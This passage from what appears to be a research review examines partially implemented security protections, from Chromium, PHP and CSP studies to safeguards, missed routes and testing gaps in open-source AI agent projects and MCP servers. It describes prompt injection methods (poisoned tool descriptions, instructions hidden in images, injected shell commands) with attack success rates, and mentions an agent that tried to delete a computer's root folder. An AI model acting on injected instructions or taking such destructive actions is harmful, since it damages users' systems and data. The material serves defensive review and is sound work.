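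Rival teams exploited 97% of the slips but only 71% of the vulnerabilities that came from gaps in understanding. Ordinary testing and review are therefore likely to catch slips but miss more of the errors in understanding, which are more common. This fits the results for the 70 junior programmers, who also had more trouble with the design than with the logic. It also gives catalog authors a reason to explain why each step of a pattern is necessary. For example, a developer who knows that a nonce must never repeat might well consider what happens after a restart.

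### Tracing vulnerabilities in Chromium, PHP and Thunderbird

Contest programs are small and new. Santos, Peruma and colleagues examined three large systems, the Chromium browser, the PHP interpreter and the Thunderbird email program, in *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities Related to Architectural Security Tactics* (2017). Santos, Tarrit and colleagues extended the work in *An Empirical Study of Tactical Vulnerabilities* (2019). The researchers studied tactics, the single design decisions from which patterns are built, and asked how many of each system's known vulnerabilities came from a tactic that was missing, badly chosen or badly implemented. They call these tactical vulnerabilities. Other vulnerabilities come from mistakes such as miscalculating the size of a block of memory.

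The researchers identified the tactics in each system and asked its developers to confirm the list. They then collected 2,386 vulnerability reports from a public database, discarded those that were invalid or that they couldn't match to a public entry in the project's bug tracker, and linked the others to the files that developers had changed to fix them. Two experienced developers read each report and its fix and decided whether a tactic was involved. As a second check, the researchers used a catalog of 727 general types of software weakness, 223 of which they had classed as tactical. The two methods agreed in 88% to 93% of cases, depending on the system, and the group settled the rest by discussion.

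Of the 1,780 vulnerabilities left, 721 (41%) were tactical. The share was 42.5% in Chromium, 38.7% in PHP and 38.2% in Thunderbird, although the PHP figure covers only 163 of its 430 reports. Input validation was the tactic most often affected, with 303 cases. Authorisation, which checks that users and programs have permission for what they are trying to do, came next with 181.

Another 121 cases fell under limiting exposure, and all of them came from importing vulnerable code from other projects. Chromium, which reuses code from the WebKit browser engine, accounted for 106. Importing vulnerable code is a different problem from implementing a protection incorrectly. Without these cases, the tactical share is about a third.

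Even a third is substantial, but the researchers counted only failures, not the protections that worked, so we can't tell what share of protections are faulty. Chromium uses the most tactics of the three systems and has the most tactical vulnerabilities, possibly just because it contains more security code. Input validation may top the list for the same reason, because large programs accept input in many places.

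For the 2019 paper, Santos and colleagues spent six months reading the reports, discussions and fixes for 632 of the tactical vulnerabilities, those belonging to the 20 most common types. They found 44 distinct root causes. Most of the types are what they call realization weaknesses, meaning that the developers had adopted a suitable tactic and implemented it incorrectly. Far fewer are omissions, in which the tactic is absent, or commissions, in which it is the wrong choice. (Relying on a visitor's network address as proof of identity is a commission, because an attacker can forge the address.)

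Many of the root causes are mundane. Chromium's list of dangerous file types to block from download left several out. PHP cut off a file path at a special character, which let attackers bypass a restriction on which files they could open. When a user cancelled a request to sign in and synchronise data, Chromium started synchronising anyway. In each case a check existed, so a reviewer who only asked whether the system validated input or authenticated users would have concluded that it did.

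The fixes were also fairly small. On average, developers changed 28 lines to fix a tactical vulnerability in PHP, 66 in Chromium and 113 in Thunderbird, spread over two to five files. Thunderbird was the only project where these fixes involved significantly more lines than fixes for other vulnerabilities.

### A login method with one line missing

The 2017 paper opens with an example from a Java web application, which shows that a partial implementation may differ only slightly from a complete one. The example is an eight-line method that logs a user in and then runs an action that requires special privileges. Lines 2 and 7 stand for omitted code, and line 8 closes the method.

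- **Line 1** declares the method and its inputs, which are an object that handles the login, the visitor's current session, and the action to run.
- **Line 3**, `lc.login()`, checks the user's credentials. If they are wrong, the method stops with an error.
- **Line 4** retrieves the identity of the user who has just logged in.
- **Line 5** stores this identity in the session. From now on, the server will treat anyone who presents the session's identifier as this user.
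- **Line 6** runs the action with the user's privileges.

Each line works, and the code lets in only users with the right password. The flaw is that line 5 uses the session the visitor had before logging in.

In an attack called session fixation, the attacker visits the site and receives a session identifier, such as A17 (a real one would be much longer). The attacker then tricks a customer into opening the site with A17 as her identifier. She logs in with her own password, and line 5 attaches her identity to A17. The attacker, who already knows A17, can now use the site as her.

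To prevent the attack, the method has to call `invalidate()` on the old session before line 3 and store the user's identity in a new session with a new identifier. Santos and colleagues class this flaw as a faulty implementation of a sound design decision to manage user sessions. The Security Session pattern's advice to use unique, hard-to-guess identifiers would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need to guess anything. A simple test that compares the identifier before and after login would have caught the flaw.

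### Missed routes and later erosion

A protection can be free of bugs and still fail because part of the program doesn't use it. PHP once had a setting called safe mode, which was supposed to stop applications on a shared server from reading one another's files. Every part of PHP that handled files had to check whether safe mode was on and, if it was, call the function that verified access. Santos and colleagues found several places where developers had not done this. A single omission could expose an application's files to others on the server. The researchers recommend using the operating system's file permissions instead.

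The contest teams had the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. The database task required nine access checks, and ten of the fifteen teams that Votipka and colleagues examined left out at least one. Several forgot the checks on administrator-only commands. These teams clearly knew about access control, since they had implemented the other checks.

Putting security code in one place seems to help. Contest teams that did so made significantly fewer slips than teams that duplicated it around the program, though more careful programmers may be more likely to organise their code this way. Chromium and Thunderbird developers reached a similar conclusion after several vulnerabilities in the checks that keep websites apart, and discussed moving those checks to one place. As with Authenticator, centralising the checks makes an unchecked route easier to find but doesn't rule one out.

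Erosion can undo an implementation that was once complete. Browsers and email programs follow the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one website from reading another site's data. Thunderbird enforced this policy by calling a function that checked where each request came from. While fixing an unrelated defect, developers removed some of those calls, and scripts could then read information about other sites' pages. The developers had not decided to give up the protection, and the calls presumably looked like part of the code they were cleaning up.

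How often this happens is unclear, because Santos and colleagues count errors in the original implementation together with errors in later maintenance. The 2017 paper reports that tactical vulnerabilities rise and fall over the years along with other vulnerabilities, but that could be because people search harder for both at the same time.

To keep a protection intact, developers also need to know where it is in the code. Hermann (2025) catalogues 68 security features that appear in source code and notes that existing techniques for locating features take much manual effort or depend on strict development processes. Hermann proposes tracking security features over the long term, starting when developers implement them. A comment that names the pattern and explains why a call must stay would be a modest version of this. The labels in Cunha and Pombo's tests go further, because the tests would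 fail if someone removed a labelled part.

### Claims, keywords and source code

A project's documentation is not a reliable guide to what its code contains. In *The Use of Security Tactics in Open Source Software Projects* (2015), Ryoo and colleagues compared the two by identifying which tactics the architects intended to use, checking whether those tactics appeared in the design, and then searching the source code for evidence that developers had tried to implement them. They conclude that developers often don't implement the original security decisions faithfully, so an architect may claim a tactic that the code does not support. Santos and colleagues add in their summary of the study that only some of the tactics, such as encryption, made it into the systems.

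The comparison was lenient. Ryoo and colleagues describe the critical first step as verifying that the code has at least some of the features a tactic requires. The session fixation example would easily pass that test, so the gap between claiming a protection and fully implementing it is probably wider than the gap they studied.

Keyword searches are even weaker evidence, although they are easy to run on thousands of projects. A search for "login" and "session" would find the faulty Java method, and a search for "replay" would find the contest function that never saved a nonce, so both would count as successes. Searches can also match comments or code that never runs, and they can miss a sound implementation whose author used different words.

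Santos and colleagues searched for keywords such as "authenticate", but they also read the documentation, browsed the source files, ran a tool that detects tactics from code, and asked the developers. When they sorted the 727 types of weakness, they used keywords only to suggest matches and then read every entry. Similarly, a rise in the number of projects with a class called `QuarantinedModel` would be evidence, at most, that an agent catalog had spread the name.

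### Content Security Policy

The clearest large-scale evidence on partial implementation comes from Content Security Policy (CSP), a browser mechanism that limits which scripts a web page may run. It is meant as a second line of defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a malicious script into someone else's page, for instance through a comment form. A site sends its CSP policy to the browser along with the page, so researchers can easily study these policies without access to the site's source code.

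Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, extracted the policies from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages. They found CSP on roughly 1.7 million hosts, or 0.16% of those in the index. These hosts used 26,011 distinct policies, of which 22,425 were active and meant to stop malicious scripts. The researchers automatically checked each policy for ways to bypass it. The table also shows the results for the 2,437 strictest policies, which by definition have neither of the two most obvious flaws.

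| Flaw | Policies meant to stop scripts | Strictest policies |
|---|---|---|
| Allows any script written directly into the page | 88% | 0% |
| Trusts a domain that attackers can misuse | 79% | 42% |
| Allows scripts from any address | 21% | 0% |
| Has no rule for plug-ins, which can also run scripts | 9% | 14% |
| **At least one flaw** | **95%** | **51%** |

The most common flaw was usually a deliberate exception. Many sites had inline scripts throughout their pages, which CSP blocks unless the policy includes the keyword `unsafe-inline`. Removing these scripts could mean rewriting large parts of the site. The keyword keeps the site working but also allows an attacker's script to run. Weichselbaum and colleagues suggest that some of these sites planned to tighten their policies later.

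The missing plug-in rule left a route open, because at the time an attacker who couldn't add an ordinary script could add a Flash object that ran one.

Developers could make the mistake of trusting an unsafe domain even while following the instructions. Policies traditionally list the domains that scripts may come from. Some domains offer an address that returns a script beginning with whatever function name the requester supplies. This is convenient for programmers and harmless by itself, but if a policy trusts the domain, an attacker can request a script from that address and supply malicious code in place of the name. Of the 15 domains that policies trusted most often, 14 hosted something an attacker could use to get around a policy, though in two cases this worked only if the policy also permitted another risky feature.

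The median policy listed 12 domains, and the researchers could bypass about 95% of policies of that length. A developer writing a safe one would have had to know what a dozen other organisations hosted on their servers, and keep checking. Weichselbaum and colleagues conclude that maintaining a secure list is infeasible for a complex application. They propose changing the pattern so that each legitimate script carries a fresh random nonce and the browser ignores any script without it. Better training for developers is unlikely to be enough when half of even the strictest implementations fail.

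Their paper also states that 99% of hosts with CSP got no benefit against malicious scripts. That figure is less informative than the 95%, because over 600,000 of the hosts were small shops on Alibaba with the same policy. Both figures are from 2016, when CSP was still fairly new, and shouldn't be read as estimates for today.

A policy can also become insecure without anyone changing it. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to track Content Security Policy (CSP) on 10,000 highly ranked domains, and they describe how site operators struggled for a long time to get it working. Even allowlists that looked secure sometimes contained a misspelled domain or one whose registration had expired. An attacker could register that domain and serve scripts that the policy already trusted. Developers who check a protection only when the code changes would miss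 an expired registration.

### Signs of a partial implementation

To find places where developers forgot to apply a pattern, it is better for a reviewer to start from the action the pattern should guard and trace every route that leads to it, including plug-ins, background jobs and error handling. Searching for the pattern's name will only find the places where developers remembered to apply it. In an email assistant built on the Dual LLM pattern, untrusted text must never reach the privileged model, so the reviewer should list everything that enters that model's context, including error messages and attachment names, which are easy to overlook. One test is to put an unusual word in an incoming email and then search for it in the privileged model's context.

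**A check that relies on something the attacker controls** is another warning sign. Santos and colleagues give the example of a PHP application that checks the user's password on the server and then stores a 1 in a cookie called "authenticated". On later visits, the application checks only the cookie. Since users can edit their own cookies, an attacker can set it to 1 and skip the password. An agent has a similar flaw if it relies on the model's output to decide whether a person has approved an action, because an injected instruction can change that output. The approval has to be in a record that the model can't write to.

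**Protection that covers only some of the data** can look complete in a quick review. One contest team added a code to each log entry that would reveal any change to that entry, but an attacker could still delete, duplicate or reorder entries unnoticed. Another team encrypted the body of each message but not the headers, so an attacker could change a header and make the receiver discard a legitimate message. The reviewer should ask what an attacker could do with whatever is left unprotected.

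**Exceptions and disabled settings** are the one case where a text search works well, because they have fixed names. A contest team chose a database library that detected tampering automatically, but switched that feature off in one line of setup code. Of the CSP policies, 10% were in report-only mode, in which the browser records violations but doesn't block them. This is sensible for testing a policy, but a site that never leaves this mode has no protection. A reviewer of an agent project can look for equivalents, such as a sandbox that a developer turned off for debugging or a wildcard in a list of permitted commands.

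Where a pattern depends on unpredictability, reviewers should check for values that never change. In 28% of the contest projects, teams used a fixed value, such as a password or encryption key written into the code, where they needed a random one. A related mistake is a list that the program reads but never updates, as in the faulty replay check. For any stored value that a protection depends on, the reviewer should be able to point to the line that writes it and say when that line runs.

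Finally, a reviewer can remove the protection and run the project's tests. If they all pass, the team will have no warning when someone removes it by accident, as happened in Thunderbird. Each check takes only a few minutes and is especially worthwhile in agent projects, because their safeguards are uneven and their code changes quickly.

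## What safeguards AI agent projects contain today

Most popular open-source agents contain some kind of safeguard, but very few have tests for prompt injection. The most detailed evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which examined the source code of 157 agent projects on GitHub. Each project had been starred (roughly, bookmarked) by at least 100 users by May 2026. To qualify, a project had to connect to a language model, include something a user could run or install, and let the model do more than write text, such as run commands or edit files. Nearly half are for programming. The sample includes well-known agents such as Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, as well as personal assistants, research tools and agents that control a browser.

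Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded where the agent can act, which safeguards limit it, what the tests cover, and how an ordinary step such as reading a file could lead to a sensitive action. They developed the categories from a varied subset of projects. Every entry had to cite material in the project's repository. A language model helped find and summarise candidate material, which the reviewers then checked by hand.

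### Approval is common, other controls less so

The table shows how many projects had each safeguard, out of those that needed it. For example, only 119 projects can control a browser, so the figure for browser restrictions excludes the other 38.

| Safeguard | Projects that need it | Projects that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation before a sensitive action | 148 that run commands | 137 (93%) |
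| Sandboxing or other isolation | 148 that run commands | 103 (70%) |
| Rules on which commands, files or tools the agent may use | 148 that run commands | 98 (66%) |
| Limits on where passwords and keys are stored, logged or passed on | 155 that handle them | 99 (64%) |
| Explicit registration of plug-ins and MCP servers | 144 that accept them | 105 (73%) |
| Limits on which sites and session data a browser agent can use | 119 that control a browser | 87 (73%) |

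Of the 148 agents that run commands, between 42 and 98 have approval, sandboxing and permission rules. The exact number depends on how many agents with one of these controls also have the other two.

The figure for approval probably overstates how often a person checks what an agent is about to do. The category includes any explicit grant of access, so it counts projects such as Cherry Studio, which requires a token from programs that call its local interface, as well as agents that ask the user before running a command. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) used a narrower category, approval by users while the agent is running, and found it in 15 of 21 production agent systems (71%) in April 2026. Sixteen of the systems let users set boundaries, such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules for the agent, though some of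 those rules are only text in an instruction file.

Dai and colleagues recorded whether a safeguard was present, not whether it worked. They counted a sandbox setting even if it left the user's home folder exposed, and an approval prompt even if users clicked through it without reading. Wang and colleagues point out that one request to a coding agent, such as reorganising the login code, can trigger dozens of approval prompts. The reviewers didn't calculate how often two people working independently would classify a project the same way. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed, which makes the categories more consistent but leaves the error rate unknown. Small differences in the table, such as 64% against 66%, therefore mean little.

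These are popular projects with public code, and commercial agents may differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for only 9 of 30 deployed agents, and no documented guardrails for another 9. Some of those companies may have safeguards they don't describe publicly. Large systems aren't necessarily protected either. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), testers who attacked two large systems found that both let agents run any code, with unrestricted access to files and the outside network.

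### One power, several routes

Dai and colleagues' main finding is that a control on one route to a capability often doesn't cover another route to it. This missed-route error also occurs in conventional software, but agents are especially prone to it because developers keep giving them new ways to act.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, can act through a shell, file tools, a browser, web requests and MCP servers. If the developer of an agent like this adds a confirmation prompt only to the tool that writes files, the model can still overwrite a file with a shell command or call an MCP server that edits files. The prompt protects the user's files only if it covers all three methods.

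Gemini CLI asks for confirmation in interactive use, and its developers test whether the model chooses the file-writing tool over a shell command when creating a file. The test is sensible, but it doesn't restrict the model's use of the shell. An attacker could inject an instruction to use the shell command, and then only a control on the shell would help.

In 123 of the 157 projects, the reviewers identified an action that the agent checks in one mode but may allow without that check through another route, such as an automatic mode, a setup script or a programming interface. Of these 123 projects, 114 have approval controls somewhere, but an approval prompt is no use when the agent runs with nobody there to answer it.

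These figures count places where security could fail, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Nearly all the projects (152) have several routes to similar powers, but Dai and colleagues don't count how many projects leave one of those routes unguarded. They also describe individual cases that look serious. In HexStrike AI, for example, an interface that requires no login can reach the host computer's shell, and the reviewers found no sandbox around it.

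They recommend attaching each control to the action or asset it protects. In the example above, the check would go in the code that changes files, which every tool would have to call, instead of in one of the tools. Authenticator applies the same principle to logins. This principle is harder to apply to an agent with a shell, because a shell command can change files without calling the project's code. The developer then needs a sandbox that limits what the whole process can write.

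### What the tests cover

The projects are weakest in testing. Of the 157 projects, 137 (87.3%) have conventional software tests and 95 (60.5%) have tests related to security or safety. 78 (49.7%) have evaluations, benchmarks or similar checks of how the agent behaves over a task. Only 8 (5.1%) have tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or other adversarial input.

Dai and colleagues also report that 97.8% of projects lack such adversarial tests, but this percentage covers only projects in which the reviewers saw the problem that the tests should address. Among all 157 projects, 149 (94.9%) lack the tests and 8 (5.1%) have them. The paper doesn't state how many projects the 97.8% is based on. The number may be 45, because the reviewers found 45 projects in which untrusted text could influence a later action, and 44 out of 45 is 97.8%, but other totals would also fit. For agent projects in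 general, 8 out of 157 is the better baseline.

The count of 45 looks low, because 119 of the projects can control a browser, and an agent that browses the web reads text written by strangers. The reviewers presumably counted only the cases where they could see the connection in the repository, so the number of agents exposed to prompt injection is probably much higher.

Even some of the eight projects test less than the label suggests. For example, oh-my-claudecode checks that the system's instructions come before any file content in a prompt, and that the program rejects file paths containing hidden control characters. These are useful checks on how the software assembles a prompt, but they don't test what the model does when a file contains a malicious instruction.

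Other research suggests that one reason for the gap is that developers mostly test the parts of an agent that behave predictably. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) took a random sample of 377 tests from 39 frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and another of 382 tests from 439 applications built with them, then sorted the tests by the component under test. Tools, parsers and similar resources accounted for about 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests. The language model accounted for about 5% of each, and prompts for about 1%.

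This choice is partly reasonable. A test of a parser gives the same result every time, but a model may answer the same question in different words, so a test that expects an exact answer will fail at random. Tools such as DeepEval address this by asking a second model to judge whether an answer meets a set of criteria. Only 1.1% of the sampled application tests used DeepEval, and none of the framework tests did.

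Failing to test prompts is a security risk because developers often put safety rules in them. For example, an agent told never to email anyone outside the company can stop following that rule when the developer rewords the prompt or the vendor updates the model. Without a test, the developer may not find out until the agent has sent such an email.

Agent projects in general are probably tested less well than these percentages imply. Hasan and colleagues narrowed thousands of applications to 1,144 that had more than one contributor and regular activity, then dropped the 705 (62%) that had fewer than two test files. Some of these may have had tests under unusual file names, but many active agent projects evidently have almost no tests.

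A test can also run a piece of code without detecting faults in it. The previous section suggested removing a protection to see whether any test fails, and *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a large scale. The researchers studied ten agents with at least 10,000 stars each, including OpenClaw, OpenHands and Browser Use. They concentrated on the code that handles the model's output, such as the code that decides whether to carry out an action the model has proposed. Their software introduced small faults into this code and then ran each project's own tests. On average, the tests caught 33.6% of the faults, ranging from 3.6% for RD-Agent to 70.9% for Kimi Code.

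Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decision points in this code and found that the tests tried every outcome for about a quarter of them. Policy guards, which allow or refuse an action, had the best coverage, with both outcomes tested for 15 of 30. The researchers suggest that guards are easy to test because a developer can substitute a fake policy that always returns "allow" or "deny". Such a test checks that the agent obeys a refusal, but not that the real policy refuses the right things.

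Kimi Code's high score seems to come from its shared set of fake models, scripted replies and simulated servers, which let developers write a new test with little preparation. OpenClaw's tests use many of the same techniques, but its developers have to assemble the pieces again for each test, and its tests caught 53% of the faults. Publishing a safety pattern with a scripted attack and a fake model to run it against might get more developers to test the pattern than written instructions would.

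### Recurring mistakes in MCP software

MCP servers are a major source of an agent's capabilities, and those capabilities are growing. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

Many of the known vulnerabilities in this software are of types programmers have dealt with for decades. For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the public CVE vulnerability database for "MCP" and found 119 records up to February 2026. Most were unrelated to agents, since the same initials also refer to things like chip packaging. Removing these, along with duplicates and incomplete records, left 24 vulnerabilities, of which 11 were in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in the development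 kits programmers use to build both.

Three types made up two-thirds of the 24 vulnerabilities. Seven were command injection, in which an attacker slips a command into a value that the software passes to the operating system. Five were path traversal, in which a file path leads out of the folder where the software is supposed to stay, and four let an attacker run code remotely by other means. The researchers attribute 18 of the vulnerabilities to poor input validation, 4 to weak access control and 3 to gaps in the protocol itself. Some have more than one cause. *Exposed by Design* (2026) likewise attributes holes in internet-facing servers to the protocol's history, in which network access was added without matching security defaults.

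In one of the path traversal cases, a safeguard was present but failed. Anthropic's server for Git, the version control system, has a setting that restricts it to a single repository. Each request from an agent includes a value called `repo_path`, which tells the server where to work. Before a fix in December 2025, the server did not properly check this value against the restriction. A request with the path `../another-repo/.git`, where the two dots mean "go up one folder", could reach a different repository. The safe method is to first work out which folder the path leads to, then check that this folder is inside the permitted one.

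The sample is small and includes only reported vulnerabilities. Twenty-one of the 24 are rated high or critical, perhaps because people take more trouble to report serious flaws. Larger studies also found widespread problems. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) assembled 53 vulnerabilities across 45 servers. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran automatic code analysis on 222 open-source servers and found at least one known type of weakness in 191 (86%). This analysis flags suspicious code, some of which may not be exploitable.

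CVE records cover bugs in individual programs, so they tend to miss mistakes in how a developer connects tools to an agent. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) lists six such mistakes.

| Mistake | How it causes harm |
|---|---|
| Policy in a tool description | The description tells the model where to "always send" results, so an attacker who alters the text can redirect them |
| Overly permissive inputs | A field for a recipient or web address accepts any value |
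| Forwarding between tools | Content from an email or document goes into a tool that sends or publishes, with no check on the destination |
| Leakage from images | Text in a screenshot influences a tool call, because the developer filters only ordinary text |
| Missing logs | Nobody can reconstruct which values the agent used in a risky action |
| Unvalidated risky inputs | The server relies on the agent to restrain itself and checks nothing |

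Hao and Tan built test versions of an email, a document and a cryptocurrency workflow and attacked them in 2,579 runs with four language models. They counted an attack as successful only if the record of tool calls or the state of the system confirmed the harm, regardless of what the agent reported. By this measure, 31.9% of attacks succeeded. Instructions hidden in images worked most often (38.7%), followed by malicious servers (34.5%) and poisoned tool descriptions (22.6%).

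They then hardened the workflows and ran an automatic checker on the versions from before and after. The number of problems it flagged fell from 27 to 16, so many remained even after specialists tried to fix them. The checker can't detect forwarding between tools or leakage from images by reading a server's description of itself. Finding those requires running the system and following the data. This makes it harder to measure the uptake of agent safety patterns from source code, because patterns such as Dual LLM are designed to control the flow of untrusted content into powerful tools.

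The six mistakes come from the researchers' analysis of how MCP systems work and where integrations go wrong, and the attack rates come from systems they built for testing. Neither shows how common each mistake is in real projects. The list is still a useful checklist for reviewing a project, and a developer can look for four of the six mistakes in an afternoon.

### Interviews with developers

Code shows which safeguards developers added but not why they left others out. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 IBM developers who worked on different agent products to rank five risks relevant to their own product. Each developer then took one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped out its causes, its consequences and the controls for each.

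The developers worried most about whether the agent would do its job. Nineteen of them raised inaccuracy, which gets worse when an agent takes many steps and errors carry over from one step to the next. Ten raised attacks on connected systems or damage to them. One developer's agent had drawn the attention of the company's security team by trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer.

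Eight developers raised the risk that an agent would break the rules set for it. Teams typically wrote these rules into the prompt, and one developer admitted that such constraints were "not really constraints". Projects rarely test their prompts, so a team may have little idea how often its agent ignores the rules.

The developers considered the product's success when deciding which risks to address. A risk got attention if it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, the safety of live systems or a client's needs. They were more reluctant to add a safeguard if it would delay the schedule, make the product less valuable or fall outside what they saw as their job. Privacy and wider effects on society tended to come later.

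Many of the controls the developers did use, such as human oversight and limits on the agent's actions, made the agent less autonomous or gave it simpler goals. The six prompt injection patterns also limit what an agent can do, so developers with these priorities may well choose not to use a pattern they know. The developers also lacked reliable ways to tell whether a control worked.

All 35 developers worked for one large company with an AI ethics board, and all had already tried to reduce the risks of an agent. Start-up developers and volunteers who maintain open-source agents may well think about these risks less. The interviews covered risks and controls in general, so it's unclear from them how many of the developers had ever consulted a pattern catalog.

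### The missing link to catalogs

None of these studies traces a safeguard to a catalog, and no published research appears to link an agent catalog to later changes in code. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that implement the six patterns Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published to guide developers towards secure agents.

The figures from Dai and colleagues can't replace such a count. The safeguards they found most often, approval and sandboxing, are not among the six. A project that separates a privileged model from a quarantined one could look the same in the table as a project that passes every email directly to a model with full powers.

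The closest thing to a count comes from Wang and colleagues. None of the 21 production systems they reviewed lets users label data as trusted or untrusted so that the software can restrict how it is used, although eight academic papers in their review propose something similar. None checks each action against the user's original request either. Such labelling resembles CaMeL's tracking of untrusted values, but it isn't one of the six patterns. A company could also be using a pattern such as plan-then-execute internally, out of users' sight.

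Wang and colleagues take the popularity of human approval as a sign that companies have found it more reliable than automation. That may be right, but a confirmation prompt also takes much less work to build than a new architecture, and it leaves the agent's abilities intact. The interviews at IBM make this second explanation at least as plausible.

Agent catalogs, like the older ones, also record what developers already do. Entries in the *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024) have a "known uses" section that lists existing systems that apply the pattern. Its entry on evaluating agents names DeepEval, which Hasan and colleagues later found in about 1% of application tests. DeepEval existed before the catalog, so its presence in those tests is not evidence that the catalog worked. But the low figure shows that being listed had not made the tool common a year later.

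Timing might help separate cause from coincidence, but the available data are poorly suited to it. Dai and colleagues took a single snapshot in May 2026, eleven months after the six patterns appeared, with no earlier one for comparison. In the vulnerability dataset, 14 of the 24 records are dated January 2025, many of them only because the original record gave a year and no month. The snapshot does provide a baseline for later studies. It found approval controls in 93% of the agents that run commands, so finding the same share after a new catalog recommends approval prompts would show no change.

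## Advice, examples and warnings at the moment of coding

Developers who never open a pattern catalog still look things up, copy code, call libraries (packages of ready-made code) and read task descriptions. Advice can reach them at any of these points without adding a step, which matters because extra steps are unpopular. In *Investigating Threat Modeling Practices in Open-Source Software Projects*, Kaur, Powers and colleagues interviewed 25 open-source developers and found that almost all think about threats ad hoc, because structured methods take more effort and seem to bring little benefit.

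Most experiments on advice, examples and warnings during coding involve cryptography or password storage, where researchers can tell safe code from unsafe code fairly easily. Agent safety patterns are harder to copy and check because they affect a whole design, so the results only partly apply to them.

### Documentation and copied examples

Official documentation is usually accurate, but developers often have to turn it into code themselves. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has code that already worked for somebody else. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, first published in *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016), that compared the two. They gave 54 Android developers, mostly students, four short programming tasks and 20 to 30 minutes for each. Some participants could use only the official documentation, some only Stack Overflow, and some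 only two books, while the rest could use any source.

The instructions barely hinted at security, but every task had both a safe and an unsafe solution. In one task, the app had to connect to a server whose certificate, which is supposed to prove the server's identity, named the wrong site. Accepting any certificate removes the error message but also lets the app connect to an impostor's server.

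| Source allowed | Tasks with working code | Secure, out of those that worked | Working and secure, out of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 40% | 18 of 21 (86%) | about 35% |
| Two books | 66% | 27 of 37 (73%) | about 48% |
| Free choice | about 52% | 19 of 29 (66%) | about 34% |
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 18 of 35 (51%) | about 35% |

The official documentation and Stack Overflow groups each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure, from about 52 attempts. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, compared with 3 in the documentation group. The documentation looks much safer in the third column because its readers finished fewer insecure programs. They also finished fewer programs altogether.

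That advantage probably shrinks outside a laboratory, because a developer with a deadline won't leave the task unfinished. Participants who could choose their own sources typically read some official documentation, then pasted code from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Their results were closer to the Stack Overflow group's. The 14 professionals finished slightly more tasks than the other participants, but their working code was no more secure.

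Insecure examples can spread widely. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) traced code from Stack Overflow into Android apps. About 30% of the cryptographic examples were insecure, and insecure code had ended up in more than 190,000 apps.

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, by Acar, Backes and colleagues, reports an experiment with five Python encryption libraries. The results suggest that the first example a developer finds can determine a security decision. Eleven people using the PyCrypto library chose DES, an obsolete cipher. Nine of them named blog or Stack Overflow posts with insecure code as their source, and the top Google results for PyCrypto encryption used DES. Nobody using M2Crypto chose an insecure cipher. Its official documentation had no examples, but the top search results used AES, the modern standard.

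Developers can still make mistakes when documentation gives a good example without explaining it. The documentation for a third library, cryptography.io, had an example that created a random salt. (A salt is a value that the program mixes into a password before hashing it, so that an attacker can't prepare a table of likely passwords.) Its users still chose a fixed salt more often than others did, and the documentation didn't explain why the salt had to be random.

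A catalog entry should include a complete example that runs, with a sentence explaining each line that must not change. If an entry on the Dual LLM pattern has only a diagram, developers will search online for the code, and the code they find may pass the quarantined model's output directly to the privileged one. Authors can check for such unsafe code by searching for their pattern and reading the first few results.

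### Simpler interfaces

A library can also reduce how many decisions a developer has to make. To encrypt a message with PyCrypto, the developer chooses a cipher, a mode of operation (how the cipher handles a message longer than one block) and a starting value, and a bad choice of any one can expose the message. PyNaCl makes most of these choices for the developer. Lo Iacono, Smith and colleagues list this principle as the "path of least resistance" in *Consolidating Principles and Patterns for Human-centred Usable Security Research and Development*, which means that the natural way to do a task should, as far as possible, also be the secure way.

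To test whether this works, Acar and colleagues emailed about 52,000 Python developers on GitHub, randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five libraries, and analysed the work of 256 who finished. Three of the libraries (PyNaCl, cryptography.io and Keyczar) were designed to be easy to use. The participants wrote code for an imaginary app whose users collect sensitive information in dangerous places, so they had good reason to think about security.

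On the simpler tasks, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, the odds that a working solution was secure were 11 times as high with PyNaCl as with PyCrypto, 19 times as high with cryptography.io and 25 times as high with Keyczar. Odds ratios can sound larger than the differences in percentages behind them. If 20% of PyCrypto solutions were secure, odds 19 times as high would mean that about 83% of cryptography.io solutions were secure, which is still a very large improvement.

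Keyczar also shows how a secure interface can fail. The odds of getting a task to work were a tenth as high with Keyczar as with PyCrypto, and Keyczar users were more likely to give up on the study. Participants complained bitterly about its documentation. Only 23 Keyczar solutions worked, and 18 of those were secure. In a real project, most of the people who struggled would presumably have switched to another library.

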